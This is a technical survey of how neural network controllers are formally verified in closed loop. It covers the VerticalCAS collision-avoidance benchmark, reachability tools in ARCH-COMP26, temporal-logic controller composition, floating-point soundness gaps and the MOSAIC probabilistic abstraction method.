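VerticalCAS is a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. It is a simplified relative of ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, and *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) cautions that it is not the system that will fly. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, specify the closed loop. The state consists of the intruder's altitude $h$ relative to the equipped aircraft, that aircraft's climb rate $v$, the time $\tau$ until the two lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Every second, the following happens:

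1. The previous advisory selects one of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs.
2. That network receives $h$, $v$ and $\tau$ and scores nine advisories, and the highest score wins. The options are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", and six orders to climb or descend at 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute.
3. The pilot chooses an acceleration $a$ from a short list that depends on the advisory.
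4. The aircraft move, according to

$$h' = h - v - \tfrac12 a, \qquad v' = v + a, \qquad \tau' = \tau - 1.$$

(The report's printed equation adds 1 to $\tau$, but its text and plots count down.)

After "do not descend" or a first order to climb, the pilot may accelerate upward at $g/4$, $7g/24$ or $g/3$, where $g$ is 32.2 feet per second squared. After "do not climb" or a first order to descend, the options are the same but downward. A strengthened order permits only $g/3$. After "clear of conflict", the options are $-g/8$, 0 and $g/8$. A pilot who is already complying with a repeated advisory doesn't accelerate.

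The encounter begins with the intruder 129 to 133 feet below the equipped aircraft, $\tau = 25$, and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". The equipped aircraft is descending toward the intruder at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The specification requires the vertical distance to exceed 100 feet after each of the next ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses.

No tool in the competition checked all possible choices of acceleration. The organisers allowed tools that could not do so efficiently to assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked both strategies, and JuliaReach checked only the first. At each step, CROWN-Reach bounds the network's outputs over the whole range of possible altitudes and checks that the network selects the same advisory throughout.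 Every check took less than half a second, and the tools gave the same result whenever they ran the same case.

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Middle response | Response toward intruder | Height lost, middle (ft) | Height lost, toward intruder (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| −22.5 | verified | falsified | 26.2 | 31.3 |
| −25.5 | falsified | falsified | 34.2 | 40.3 |
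| −28.5 | falsified | falsified | 43.2 | 49.6 |

The last two columns come from a hand calculation that assumes the network immediately outputs "do not descend" or a first order to climb and keeps doing so until the descent stops. An aircraft that is initially descending at speed $u$ and accelerates upward at $a$ loses $uk - \tfrac12 a k^2$ feet in $k$ seconds. From the closest starting position, it can safely lose up to 29 feet. Comparing the losses with this limit reproduces all eight verdicts.

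### The same networks with a different pilot

At −22.5 feet per second, the networks pass with one pilot and fail with the other. The two pilots' upward accelerations differ by $g/24$, about 4% of the acceleration of gravity. The verdict depends on an assumption about how the pilot accelerates, so examining the networks' weights cannot settle it.

No network could have passed at the two faster descent rates. The strongest upward acceleration on any of the lists is $g/3$. Even if the pilot applies it from the first second, an aircraft descending at 25.5 feet per second loses 29.5 feet in two seconds, which is half a foot too much from the closest permitted start. At 28.5 feet per second, it gets too close from every permitted start. The "falsified" results in these rows therefore show that the encounter began too late, and are not evidence of a bad network.

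The positive verdicts do not prove the full specification, because each strategy covers only one response to any given sequence of advisories. With three options a second, the pilot has up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ ways to respond over ten seconds. The strategy that always moves toward the intruder minimises the distance only one second at a time, so it may not be the worst case. The pilot's acceleration also changes the climb rate that the next network receives. A weak response might trigger a strengthened order, while a firmer one might lead to an early "clear of conflict" and leave the aircraft closer to the intruder.

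A negative verdict, by contrast, applies to the full specification, because one permitted response that breaks the limit is enough to refute it. The 2026 results therefore show that the specification as written fails at climb rates of −22.5, −25.5 and −28.5, but they don't settle whether it holds at −19.5. They also don't cover climb rates between these four values.

The specification tests only vertical distance, over ten steps in which $\tau$ falls from 25 to 15. Sasaki and colleagues' definition of a near mid-air collision also requires the aircraft to be close horizontally, and the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from that when the check ends. In a falsified run, the aircraft therefore lose vertical separation but may not end up in a near collision. Because the check ends this early, a verified run does not cover the moment of greatest danger.

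Real pilots can also act in ways the lists don't include. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that a pilot may respond late and may even be accelerating in the wrong direction. If the pilot at −19.5 feet per second holds that rate for one second before reacting, the aircraft loses 37 feet in three seconds even with the strongest permitted response afterward, which breaks the limit from every permitted start. This is the only rate that both strategies verified, and that result requires the pilot to react in less than a second.

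One remedy is to verify a range of pilot behaviour instead of a single choice, as the 2019 reachability study did for VerticalCAS. After "do not climb", "do not descend" or a first order to climb or descend, the modelled pilot may take any acceleration between $g/4$ and $g/3$ in the advised direction, and the method tracks all the resulting states. There are more states to track, and the verifier may have to handle several advisories at once, but a positive result covers every pilot in the range. Including pilots who respond late would require a further change to the model.

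### Copying the table and measuring probabilities

Some recent work on these systems has returned to checking single decisions. Christensen and colleagues combine each network with a small lookup table in a design called a Safety Net. After training, they run the network at every point of the grid on which the original table is defined and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. VerticalCAS has 4,053,465 such points for each of its nine networks. In the best configurations, the networks reproduce at least 97% of the data, and the lookup table corrects the rest.

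The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, but real aircraft are almost always between grid points. An earlier version of the method addressed this by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes. A fast bounding tool checked each box, exact solvers checked the boxes it could not decide, and the table stored any boxes that remained unproven. This covers continuous regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of $\tau$.

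Neither version shows that the original table prevents collisions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, note that Jeannin and colleagues showed the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe. A network that copied the table perfectly would inherit such faults. Teuber and colleagues also cite Bak and Tran (2022), who analysed an early ACAS Xu prototype in closed loop and found the compressed network unsafe. Bak and Tran's method rounds states to a grid, so according to Teuber and colleagues it analyses a surrogate of the original system.

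*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network gives an unsafe output when its inputs follow a given distribution. The gap between the bounds is consistently narrower than with ProbStar, an earlier tool. These probabilities still apply to a single decision. Calculating the risk of an encounter from them would require the distribution of states that the aircraft actually visit, which depends on earlier advisories.

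The 2026 paper describes the property it tests, P2, as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the best option. In Reluplex, the second property concerns a distant, slower intruder and forbids "clear of conflict" from being the worst option. These requirements are very different, so a probability of violating "P2" is unclear unless the formula is stated.

### A one-step check that covers the whole encounter

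Checking single decisions can prove that encounters are safe if the condition on each decision takes the future into account. Teuber and colleagues start from a control envelope, a rule that permits certain advisories in each state. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved, with no time limit, that an aircraft that always follows this rule avoids collision. Their proof includes an invariant, a set of states that the aircraft cannot leave while it follows the rule. It remains to show that the network outputs only permitted advisories throughout the invariant. This can be checked one decision at a time, but the conditions are polynomials, which most network verifiers can't handle directly.

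They applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, larger than the competition's. The intruder flies level, the relative altitude is between -8,000 and 8,000 feet, and $\tau$ is between 6 and 40 seconds. Of the eight networks they checked, the two for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six failed, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each.

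In one of these counterexamples, the pilot has received an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The network then issues an advisory to descend at the same rate, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The reward used in training penalized such reversals but did not rule them out.

The two positive results have limits. Teuber and colleagues excluded "clear of conflict" advisories from the analysis, as earlier work had. When they allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks that had passed.

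## Spacecraft docking and robot navigation: computing closed-loop reachable sets

In VerticalCAS, a short formula gives the aircraft's position one second after each advisory. Most machines move continuously between decisions, under forces that depend on their position, and a safety proof has to cover every moment of that motion. Closed-loop reachability tools compute a set that contains every state the machine could be in, then update that set as time advances.

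One of the hardest cases in the 2026 competition is a spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues describe a small craft that approaches a passive one and must slow down as it gets closer:

$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2 + \dot s_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}, \qquad n = 0.001027.$$

$s_x$ and $s_y$ give the craft's position in metres relative to the other craft, the dots mark velocities, and $n$ is the orbital rate in radians per second. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the thrust once a second. The speed limit has to hold for 40 seconds from every start with both coordinates between 70 and 106 and both velocity components between −0.28 and 0.28. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit, but no tool in the competition proved this for all these starts.

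### One control period

The network chooses a thrust, the thrust stays constant for a second, and then the network chooses again. Engineers call this arrangement sample-and-hold. For each period, a reachability tool does the following:

1. It takes a set $X_k$ that contains every state the closed loop can occupy at the $k$-th decision.
2. It bounds the network's outputs over $X_k$, which gives a set $U_k$ of possible actions.
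3. It encloses the motion until the next decision, for every state in $X_k$ and every action in $U_k$. This produces a tube that covers all moments of the period, and a set $X_{k+1}$ at its end.
4. It compares the tube with the specification and starts again from $X_{k+1}$.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the same alternation between bounding the controller and propagating the dynamics. If the model moves in discrete steps, the third stage is a formula. In that case, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the network and the formula as a single function $g$ and bounds it all at once, so the new set contains $g(x)$ for every $x$ in the old one.

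Computing the exact reachable sets is intractable for nonlinear systems with neural controllers, so the tools compute over-approximations. As with bounds on a single decision, a tube that avoids every unsafe state proves safety, in this case for the whole horizon, while an overlap may be spurious and leaves the result "unknown". Proving a controller unsafe requires an actual run that violates the specification. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one violates the specification, CORA encloses it using its reachability algorithm to account for numerical errors in the simulation. The test for reaching a goal is stricter because the whole computed set must fit inside the goal region.

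### Why the enclosure grows

Suppose a cart starts at a position $x$ between −1 and 1. The network outputs $u = -x/2$, and the cart moves to $x + u$, so every step halves its distance from the origin. A tool that stores only ranges computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for $u$, adds it to the range for $x$, and gets −1.5 to 1.5 for the next position. The extremes come from combinations that cannot occur, such as $x = 1$ with $u = 0.5$. Each later step multiplies the range by 1.5 again. After ten steps the cart is within 0.001 of the origin, but the computed range extends to ±58.

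A zonotope avoids this by recording where each piece of uncertainty comes from. It is a set of the form

$$\{\, c + a_1 g_1 + \dots + a_m g_m \;:\; -1 \le a_i \le 1 \,\},$$

with a centre $c$ and fixed vectors $g_i$. The cart's position is $a_1$ and its action is $-a_1/2$, with the same $a_1$ in both, so the sum is $a_1/2$ and the enclosure shrinks as it should. Linear operations on zonotopes are exact. Wherever the network bends, the tool replaces the curve with a straight line plus an error term, and each error term adds a new vector. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow powers and products of the $a_i$ and can therefore follow curved sets.

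Taylor models serve the same purpose for continuous motion. A Taylor model writes the state at time $t$ as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval for everything the polynomial misses:

$$x(t) \in p(x_0, t) + [-r, r].$$

Two of the competition's tools, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, enclose the motion this way. CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network's outputs and combines them with the Taylor model, while JuliaReach passes zonotopes through the network.

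All these representations still leave some excess, and how it compounds depends on the size of the set. Suppose the real closed loop multiplies the radius of a set by $\lambda$ in each period. The docking network's units compute tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and the gap between a smooth curve and a straight line grows roughly with the square of the range. A simple model of the enclosure's radius is then

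$$r_{k+1} = \lambda r_k + c\,r_k^2.$$

If $\lambda < 1$, the enclosure shrinks when $r_0$ is below $(1-\lambda)/c$ and grows when it is above. For $\lambda = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, an initial radius of 0.75 falls to 0.40 after 15 periods, while an initial radius of 1.5 grows to more than 290, even though the real runs converge from both. The model exaggerates the later growth because tanh stays between −1 and 1. Still, a tool can fail badly on a stable controller just because the starting set is too wide.

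As with a single network, the usual remedy is to split the initial set, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Another remedy is to avoid restarting from a simplified set after every period. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) discusses "one-shot" reachability, which bounds all $K$ steps together as a single function of the initial set. This reduces the error added per step, but the function to bound is much larger. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward sets with backward sets, which contain the states that lead to a given region. In its experiments, this approach performed better than existing reachability methods.

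### The tight corner of the docking problem

CORA ran on the docking problem for 95 seconds and returned "unknown". JuliaReach was also not precise enough at first, but it succeeded in about 7 seconds after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. CROWN-Reach and the fourth tool, immrax, have no listed results. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a reachable set that "explodes over time" when describing CORA's results, and to the competition's only nonlinear specification when discussing open challenges.

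The starting set makes both problems worse. The speed limit is tightest at its corner closest to the other craft, which is 99 metres away and has both coordinates equal to 70.

| Starting velocities | Highest speed (m/s) | Limit at the corner (m/s) | Margin (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full range, ±0.28 | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.007 |
| Half range, ±0.14 | 0.198 | 0.403 | 0.205 |

The craft has a mass of 12 kg, so a thrust of 0.1 newtons changes its speed by about 0.008 metres per second in one second. If the computed range of thrusts at the corner includes a thrust this large in the direction of travel, the enclosure crosses the limit within the first control period. The bounds must be this precise over a set that is 36 metres wide in each direction. Splitting the set tightens the bounds on the thrust, but the piece containing the corner still has a margin of only 0.007 metres per second, however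 small the piece is.

The specification also makes verification harder later in the run, because its speed limit depends on distance. A tool that bounds speed and distance separately will check the highest speed in the set against the limit at the shortest distance, even if no run reaches both at once. This loses no precision on the initial set, which contains a state with both the highest speed and the shortest distance.

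Halving the velocities leaves almost thirty times as much margin below the speed limit, but it also removes the starts in which the controller matters most. With its engine off, a craft moving inward from the tight corner at full speed would break the limit after about 11 seconds, because the limit falls as the distance shrinks. The network therefore has to brake. From any start in JuliaReach's smaller set, the craft would be safe for all 40 seconds without any thrust, since its initial speed is at most 0.198, orbital effects add no more than about 0.014, and the limit stays above 0.38. JuliaReach therefore proves that the closed loop is safe only from starts where doing nothing would also be safe. It is still unproved that the network always brakes in time when it has to.

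### Training a network that is easier to verify

The competition's navigation benchmark compares two training methods on the same task. A robot starts near the point (3, 3). Both its coordinates must be between −0.5 and 0.5 after six seconds, and it must never enter a square obstacle on the straight line to the goal. A neural network sets the robot's acceleration and turning rate five times a second, so a proof covers 30 control periods.

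Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. The developers trained one by ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. For the other, they used set-based training, which replaces each state with a set of states around it, passes the set through the network and updates the weights based on the set of outputs.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
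|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |

CORA could verify the ordinary network only by splitting the starting set repeatedly. Set-based training has an advantage with three different set representations, so the advantage is probably not specific to one algorithm. It follows from the way excess builds up. If a network gives similar actions in neighbouring states, $U_k$ stays small, and so does the excess that enters the next period. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both networks meet the specification, so the long proof times are not evidence that the ordinary network drives badly.

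Sasaki and colleagues do not report how well either robot drives, for example how much energy it uses or how close it comes to the obstacle. Some loss of performance is generally likely, because a network that reacts less to differences between states also corrects errors more slowly. If the network in the cart example output $-x/10$ instead of $-x/2$, the naive enclosure would grow by 10% per step instead of 50%, which is easier to handle. But the cart would still have 35% of its initial error after ten steps, compared with 0.1% under $-x/2$.

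Engineers can also make this trade after training. The 2020 competition report, *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2020), describes ReachNN\*, a tool that can replace a hard-to-verify controller with a new network trained to imitate it. The new network has a smaller Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a network can magnify the difference between two inputs. As with the controllers extracted from recurrent networks, any proof covers only the replacement.

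A controller described as robust can still fail its specification. The 2026 competition includes a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller for a pendulum with two joints. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the less robust one, and three tools found that the more robust one violates its requirement. The results can't be compared directly, because the more robust controller must keep all angles and velocities between −1.5 and 1.5, while the less robust one must keep them between −1.7 and 2.

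### What the competition's tools can handle

The competition began in 2019. In 2020, four tools attempted seven benchmarks, and each team ran its tool on its own machines. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, and none of these tools had taken part in 2020. Teams now submit their software in containers and the organisers run everything on the same hardware, which makes the running times easier to compare (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*).

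Progress on the verdicts has slowed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) already used the same 12 benchmarks as the year before, and Sasaki and colleagues found the 2026 verdicts essentially unchanged from 2025. The main gain was speed. JuliaReach, for instance, needed 14 minutes for the less robust double pendulum, down from 40.

No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Verifiers can analyse much larger networks in isolation, but here they have to repeat the analysis at every control step. A cart-pole controller that acts every 0.02 seconds makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and each one can add over-approximation error. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on this benchmark because of the high control frequency.

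The tools differ most in how much of the starting set they can cover. Three of the proofs in the 2026 report hold only for a reduced set:

| Benchmark | Tool | Reduction | Share of the original volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | JuliaReach | two of four ranges to 50% | 25% |
| Cart-pole | CORA | all four ranges to 40% | 2.6% |
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | six ranges to 1% | one trillionth |

CORA's summary table marks the cart-pole result with a tick and an asterisk, so a reader who counts ticks would overestimate what CORA proved. Other tools covered the full set for the quadrotor drone, which has to climb to a given altitude. CORA took 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes after dividing the set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach's difficulty therefore came from its own precision, not the drone's controller.

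### When the controller acts continuously

The single pendulum is a rod with a ball at the top. It starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, falling outward at 0 to 0.2 radians per second. The network has to bring the angle to between 0 and 1 radian within half a second and keep it there until one second has passed. In the benchmark, the network sets the torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified this version.

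The version of immrax in the competition supports only continuous feedback, in which the network adjusts the torque at every instant. Under this feedback, the pendulum fails even with the same weights and equations of motion. It does not get below 1 radian in time when it starts from the largest angle and the largest outward velocity.

A small difference in timing can change the verdict. To get from that start to 1 radian in half a second, a pendulum with constant acceleration would need to accelerate inward at 2.2 radians per second squared, and it would arrive at 0.9 radians per second. If it were a hundredth of a second late, it would still be 0.009 radians outside the permitted range at the deadline. The sampled controller may do better because its torque cannot weaken between decisions as the pendulum speeds up.

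The time between decisions is part of the closed loop, so a proof applies only to the timing in its model. In this case, assuming continuous feedback gives the wrong answer about the sampled system. An engineer might consider that assumption conservative, since intuitively a controller that reacts immediately should do at least as well as one that reacts with a delay. If the controller had passed under continuous feedback but failed when sampled, the same assumption would have produced a false assurance.

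### Tasks with several stages

Most of the competition's requirements have one stage, such as avoiding an obstacle and reaching a goal. For longer tasks, *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) combines reachable sets with an automaton. It assumes a drone already has several trained networks, each of which flies it toward one region. A program then searches for a sequence of these networks that satisfies a given formula from every state in the starting set.

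The formulas belong to co-safe LTL, the part of LTL in which a finite run is enough to show that the formula holds. "Visit A and B while avoiding the obstacles until then" is co-safe, but "keep returning to the charger" is not. The program translates the formula into an automaton and treats each transition between two modes as a reach-avoid task:

1. It picks a possible next mode and a network trained to fly toward the corresponding region.
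2. It computes the reachable sets under that network, one time step after another.
3. It accepts the transition if all the sets up to some step $H-1$ lie where the automaton stays in its current mode, and the set at step $H$ lies entirely in the region that triggers the change.
4. It uses the set at step $H$ as the starting set for the next network.
5. If no network works, it goes back and tries a different route through the automaton.

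The drone has six state variables and linear dynamics, and each network has two hidden layers of 30 ReLUs. In one example, the drone has to visit two regions in either order and avoid two obstacles. The program found a schedule that uses one network for three steps and the other for three more. In another example, the drone can choose between two regions, but the network for one of them was trained on only 100 data points instead of 16,000. The program could not prove that this network ever brings the drone to its region, so it used the other one.

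The third example failed. The drone had to reach region 1 before entering region 2, but one of the reachable sets on the way lay completely inside region 2. Since the computed set contains every real state, every run with that network enters region 2 too early, and the failure is not due to a loose enclosure.

In other cases, the program can miss a solution that exists. The enclosures may be too large, and the search is not exhaustive. For example, it never tries flying the drone to a better position within the current mode before starting the next stage. The program also requires the whole reachable set to be inside the target region at the same step. If runs from different starting points pass through a small target at different times, every run may succeed even though no single reachable set fits inside it.

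That last problem also arises in signal temporal logic (STL), a common language for timed requirements on physical quantities. STL puts time intervals on the operators and uses inequalities instead of labels such as "hole". The pendulum's requirement is $G_{[0.5,1]}(0 \le \theta \le 1)$. A run's robustness is the margin by which it satisfies the formula. For "always", this is the smallest margin during the interval, and for "eventually" the largest. Any docking run from the tight corner at full speed has a robustness of at most 0.007. A tool can compute a lower bound on the margin over each reachable set and combine the bounds in the same way. If the result is positive, every run satisfies the formula. For "always", the result is too low only when the computed sets include states that no run can reach, but for "eventually" the check can also fail because different runs satisfy the requirement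 at different moments.

### Unknown dynamics and an oily wheel

The 2022 method needs exact linear dynamics. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends it to robots whose dynamics are available only as a simulator with bounded noise. To move a set of states forward by one step, the program draws 600,000 states from the set and simulates a step from each. It then takes the convex hull of the results (the smallest convex shape that contains them) and adds a margin of 0.03 on all sides.

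This turns the proof into a statistical guarantee. Each set contains all reachable states with probability at least 0.9996. A simulated robot needed 33 steps to visit two regions, so the confidence that all 33 sets are correct is at least $0.9996^{33}$, or about 0.987. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues write that the method satisfies the task "with probability one", but their theorem gives only this lower bound. If all 33 sets are correct, every run in the simulator satisfies the formula, so the remaining 1.3% is the chance that the proof is invalid, not an estimate of how often the robot fails.

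Greater precision again requires more computation. With 50,000 samples, the analysis took 12 seconds instead of 66, but the margin had to grow from 0.03 to 0.1. The enlarged sets overlapped the obstacles on the second stage, so the program rejected a controller it had accepted before.

Wang and colleagues also ran the schedule on a real wheeled robot, with a guarantee of 0.983 for 43 steps. The robot completed the task from all 11 starting positions they tried, but 11 successes alone are compatible with a failure probability of up to 24% at 95% confidence. More worryingly, some of the measured paths lay slightly outside the reachable sets, which should almost never happen if the model is accurate. The researchers suspect imperfect localisation and model errors.

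They then put oil on one of the wheels. The robot left its reachable sets and hit an obstacle. The guarantee assumed that noise changes each state variable by at most 0.002 per step, and the slipping wheel probably disturbed the state by more than that.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A property proved about a network can also fail when the network runs on a computer. Proofs usually treat the network's outputs as exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. So $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ is 0, while $(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1$ is 1. A verifier may correctly prove that a network's output is 1 in real arithmetic while the deployed network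 outputs 0.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can be exploited. They took a pretrained network that an exact verifier had certified as robust and efficiently searched for counterexamples. They also constructed networks that cause a faster, approximate verifier to give wrong results. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found only a few papers on verification that took floating-point arithmetic into account.

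Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve the problem. Many tools round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the computed range always contains the exact real output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this theoretical soundness and prove that it does not imply practical soundness, which requires the range to contain the output that the deployed computer produces. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network and input may give different outputs. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and behave differently once deployed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, and they argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve.

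These attacks use networks or inputs designed to cause trouble. In a small controller from ordinary training, rounding errors are usually tiny. Rounding the craft's speed, about 0.4 metres per second, to a 32-bit number once introduces an error hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the docking problem's narrowest margin, 0.007 metres per second. But if the network comes from an untrusted supplier, a proof in real arithmetic does not rule out a hidden switch of this kind. Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must model floating-point errors accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations. In a closed loop, a conservative verifier would enlarge $U_k$ in every control period to cover the rounding on the deployed hardware, and that extra width would compound with the rest of the excess.

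## Cart-pole and pendulum: bounding failure probability by abstraction

A reachable set contains every state the system can reach, but it doesn't include how likely each one is. If a motor sometimes misfires, the set includes the states reached under the worst sequence of misfires, so a controller that fails once in a million runs gets the same verdict as one that always fails. COOL-MC calculates probabilities, but only for a finite set of states. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) combines reachable sets with probability calculations. Its algorithm, MOSAIC, replaces a continuous closed loop with a finite MDP and computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

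Bacci and Parker tested their abstraction method on two Gym tasks: cart-pole, and a pendulum task in which the controller pushes a pivoting pole left or right to keep it upright. A run fails when the pole tips too far to recover. The hardware is faulty and, with probability 0.2, executes an action twice in the same step. The policies are deep Q-networks with three layers of 64 units, trained with this fault present.

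### One start is easy, a box of starts is not

From a single starting state, the closed loop is a small Markov chain. The network picks one action and the physics is deterministic, so chance only decides whether the action repeats. Every state therefore has at most two successors, and seven steps lead to at most $2^7 = 128$ final states. Let $F_k(s)$ be the probability of failure within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is a failure state. Otherwise $F_0(s) = 0$ and

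$$F_k(s) = 0.8\,F_{k-1}(s_1) + 0.2\,F_{k-1}(s_2),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states after one push and after two. A computer can work this out almost instantly.

A safety claim has to cover a range of starting angles and speeds, which contains infinitely many starts. Each start has its own tree of outcomes, and neighbouring starts can have very different trees because the network may push left in one state and right in the next. Checking a grid of starts would leave gaps, and a fine grid takes a lot of computation. Bacci's thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), compares MOSAIC with a program that lists every state to three decimal places. At that precision, a box only 0.1 wide in each of cart-pole's four variables contains about 100 million starts. Bacci stopped the comparison at six steps because longer horizons took more than five hours.

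### Turning boxes into an MDP

MOSAIC works with boxes, which give a range for each variable:

1. It covers the starting states with boxes.
2. It splits each box into regions in which the network picks the same action everywhere.
3. It pushes each region through the equations of motion, once for a single execution of the action and once for a double one. Interval arithmetic gives a new box that contains every possible result.
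4. It records the two new boxes as successors of the region, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.
5. If any part of a new box lies in the failure set, it marks the whole box as failed and goes no further from there. It repeats the process for the other boxes until it reaches the horizon.
6. It passes the finished MDP to PRISM, which computes the highest probability of reaching a failed box.

The splitting uses branch and bound, as the verifiers for collision-avoidance networks do. Bacci and Parker add a last layer to the network whose output is negative exactly where the network picks a given action. The program repeatedly halves a box along its longest side until the bounds on this output exclude zero. Boxes cannot exactly follow a slanted boundary between two actions, so the halving has to stop at some chosen precision. For the final bound to be sound, any box still undecided must allow both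 actions.

Each choice in this MDP selects the region of the box that contains the real state. On the slippery grid, a choice was an action that a policy could take, but here the network has already determined every action. A box doesn't record which of its regions contains the real state, so PRISM takes the maximum over all choices to cover every possibility.

### Why the bound is sound

The main theorem states that for every real state $s$ in a box $b$,

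$$F_k(s) \le F_k^{\max}(b),$$

where $F_k^{\max}(b)$ is the maximum failure probability in the MDP. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, a real state counts as failed only if it lies in the failure set, and then its box counts as failed too.

With $k$ steps left, consider the choice that selects the region containing $s$. The network picks the same action throughout this region, so the real loop and the MDP have the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. The real successors $s_1$ and $s_2$ lie in the successor boxes $b_1$ and $b_2$, for which the bound on $k-1$ steps already holds. Therefore

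$$F_k(s) \le 0.8\,F_{k-1}^{\max}(b_1) + 0.2\,F_{k-1}^{\max}(b_2) \le F_k^{\max}(b).$$

The last step holds because the maximum over all regions is at least as large as the value for this one.

### What refinement recovers

Suppose a starting box has two regions. In the left region, the pole falls only if the action repeats, and in the right region it never falls. The MDP has a choice for each region, with failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0, and the whole box gets the maximum, 0.2, as its bound. If an engineer requires a failure probability below 0.1, this bound can't certify any start in the box, even those on the right that carry no risk. Splitting the box between the two regions lowers the bound on the right to 0 and leaves the bound on the left at 0.2, without changing the controller.

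The pessimism can also compound over time. Suppose every run from the right-hand region stays there, but the boxes that enclose the run's later positions always overlap the left-hand region. The first step is safe, but at each of the next six the MDP allows the run to be in the left-hand region. The bound for seven steps is then $1 - 0.8^6$, about 0.74, although the true probability is 0.

MOSAIC counters this by splitting the starting boxes whose bounds exceed the required threshold and rebuilding the MDP from the smaller pieces. Smaller starting boxes lead to smaller successors, which are less likely to overlap a risky region. It stops when every starting box is below the threshold or when the boxes reach a minimum size. A box that remains above the threshold may be dangerous or may just have a loose bound, and MOSAIC cannot determine which because it computes no lower bound on the failure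 probability.

### Seven steps

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| Abstract states | up to about 160,000 | up to about 75,000 |
| After 50 refinements | up to about 225,000 | not reported |
| Time | roughly 50 minutes | roughly 30 minutes |

For the pendulum, MOSAIC proved that the failure probability over seven steps is zero for part of the starting set. The 50 refinements extended this result to more areas and lowered the bounds in many others. For cart-pole, the bounds were close to zero over large parts of the starting set. These results cover every starting state in a box and need no confidence level, but they assume that the equations of motion are exact and that each action repeats with probability 0.2, independently of the others.

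Seven steps is very short compared with a training episode, which could last up to 1,000 steps, with about 200 repeated actions. A seven-step run has an average of 1.4 repeated actions. If a step lasts 0.02 seconds, as in the competition's cart-pole benchmark, seven steps take 0.14 seconds. A bound of zero over that time may be due to good control, or it may just mean that no pole could fall so quickly from that starting state.

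The horizon is hard to extend because the model branches at every step. If every box splits into three regions and each region has two successors, the number of boxes grows sixfold per step. One starting box then leads to about 280,000 boxes at the seventh step and 1.7 million at the eighth. Merging can reduce these numbers, and MOSAIC stores boxes in a search tree to avoid analysing the network twice over the same area.

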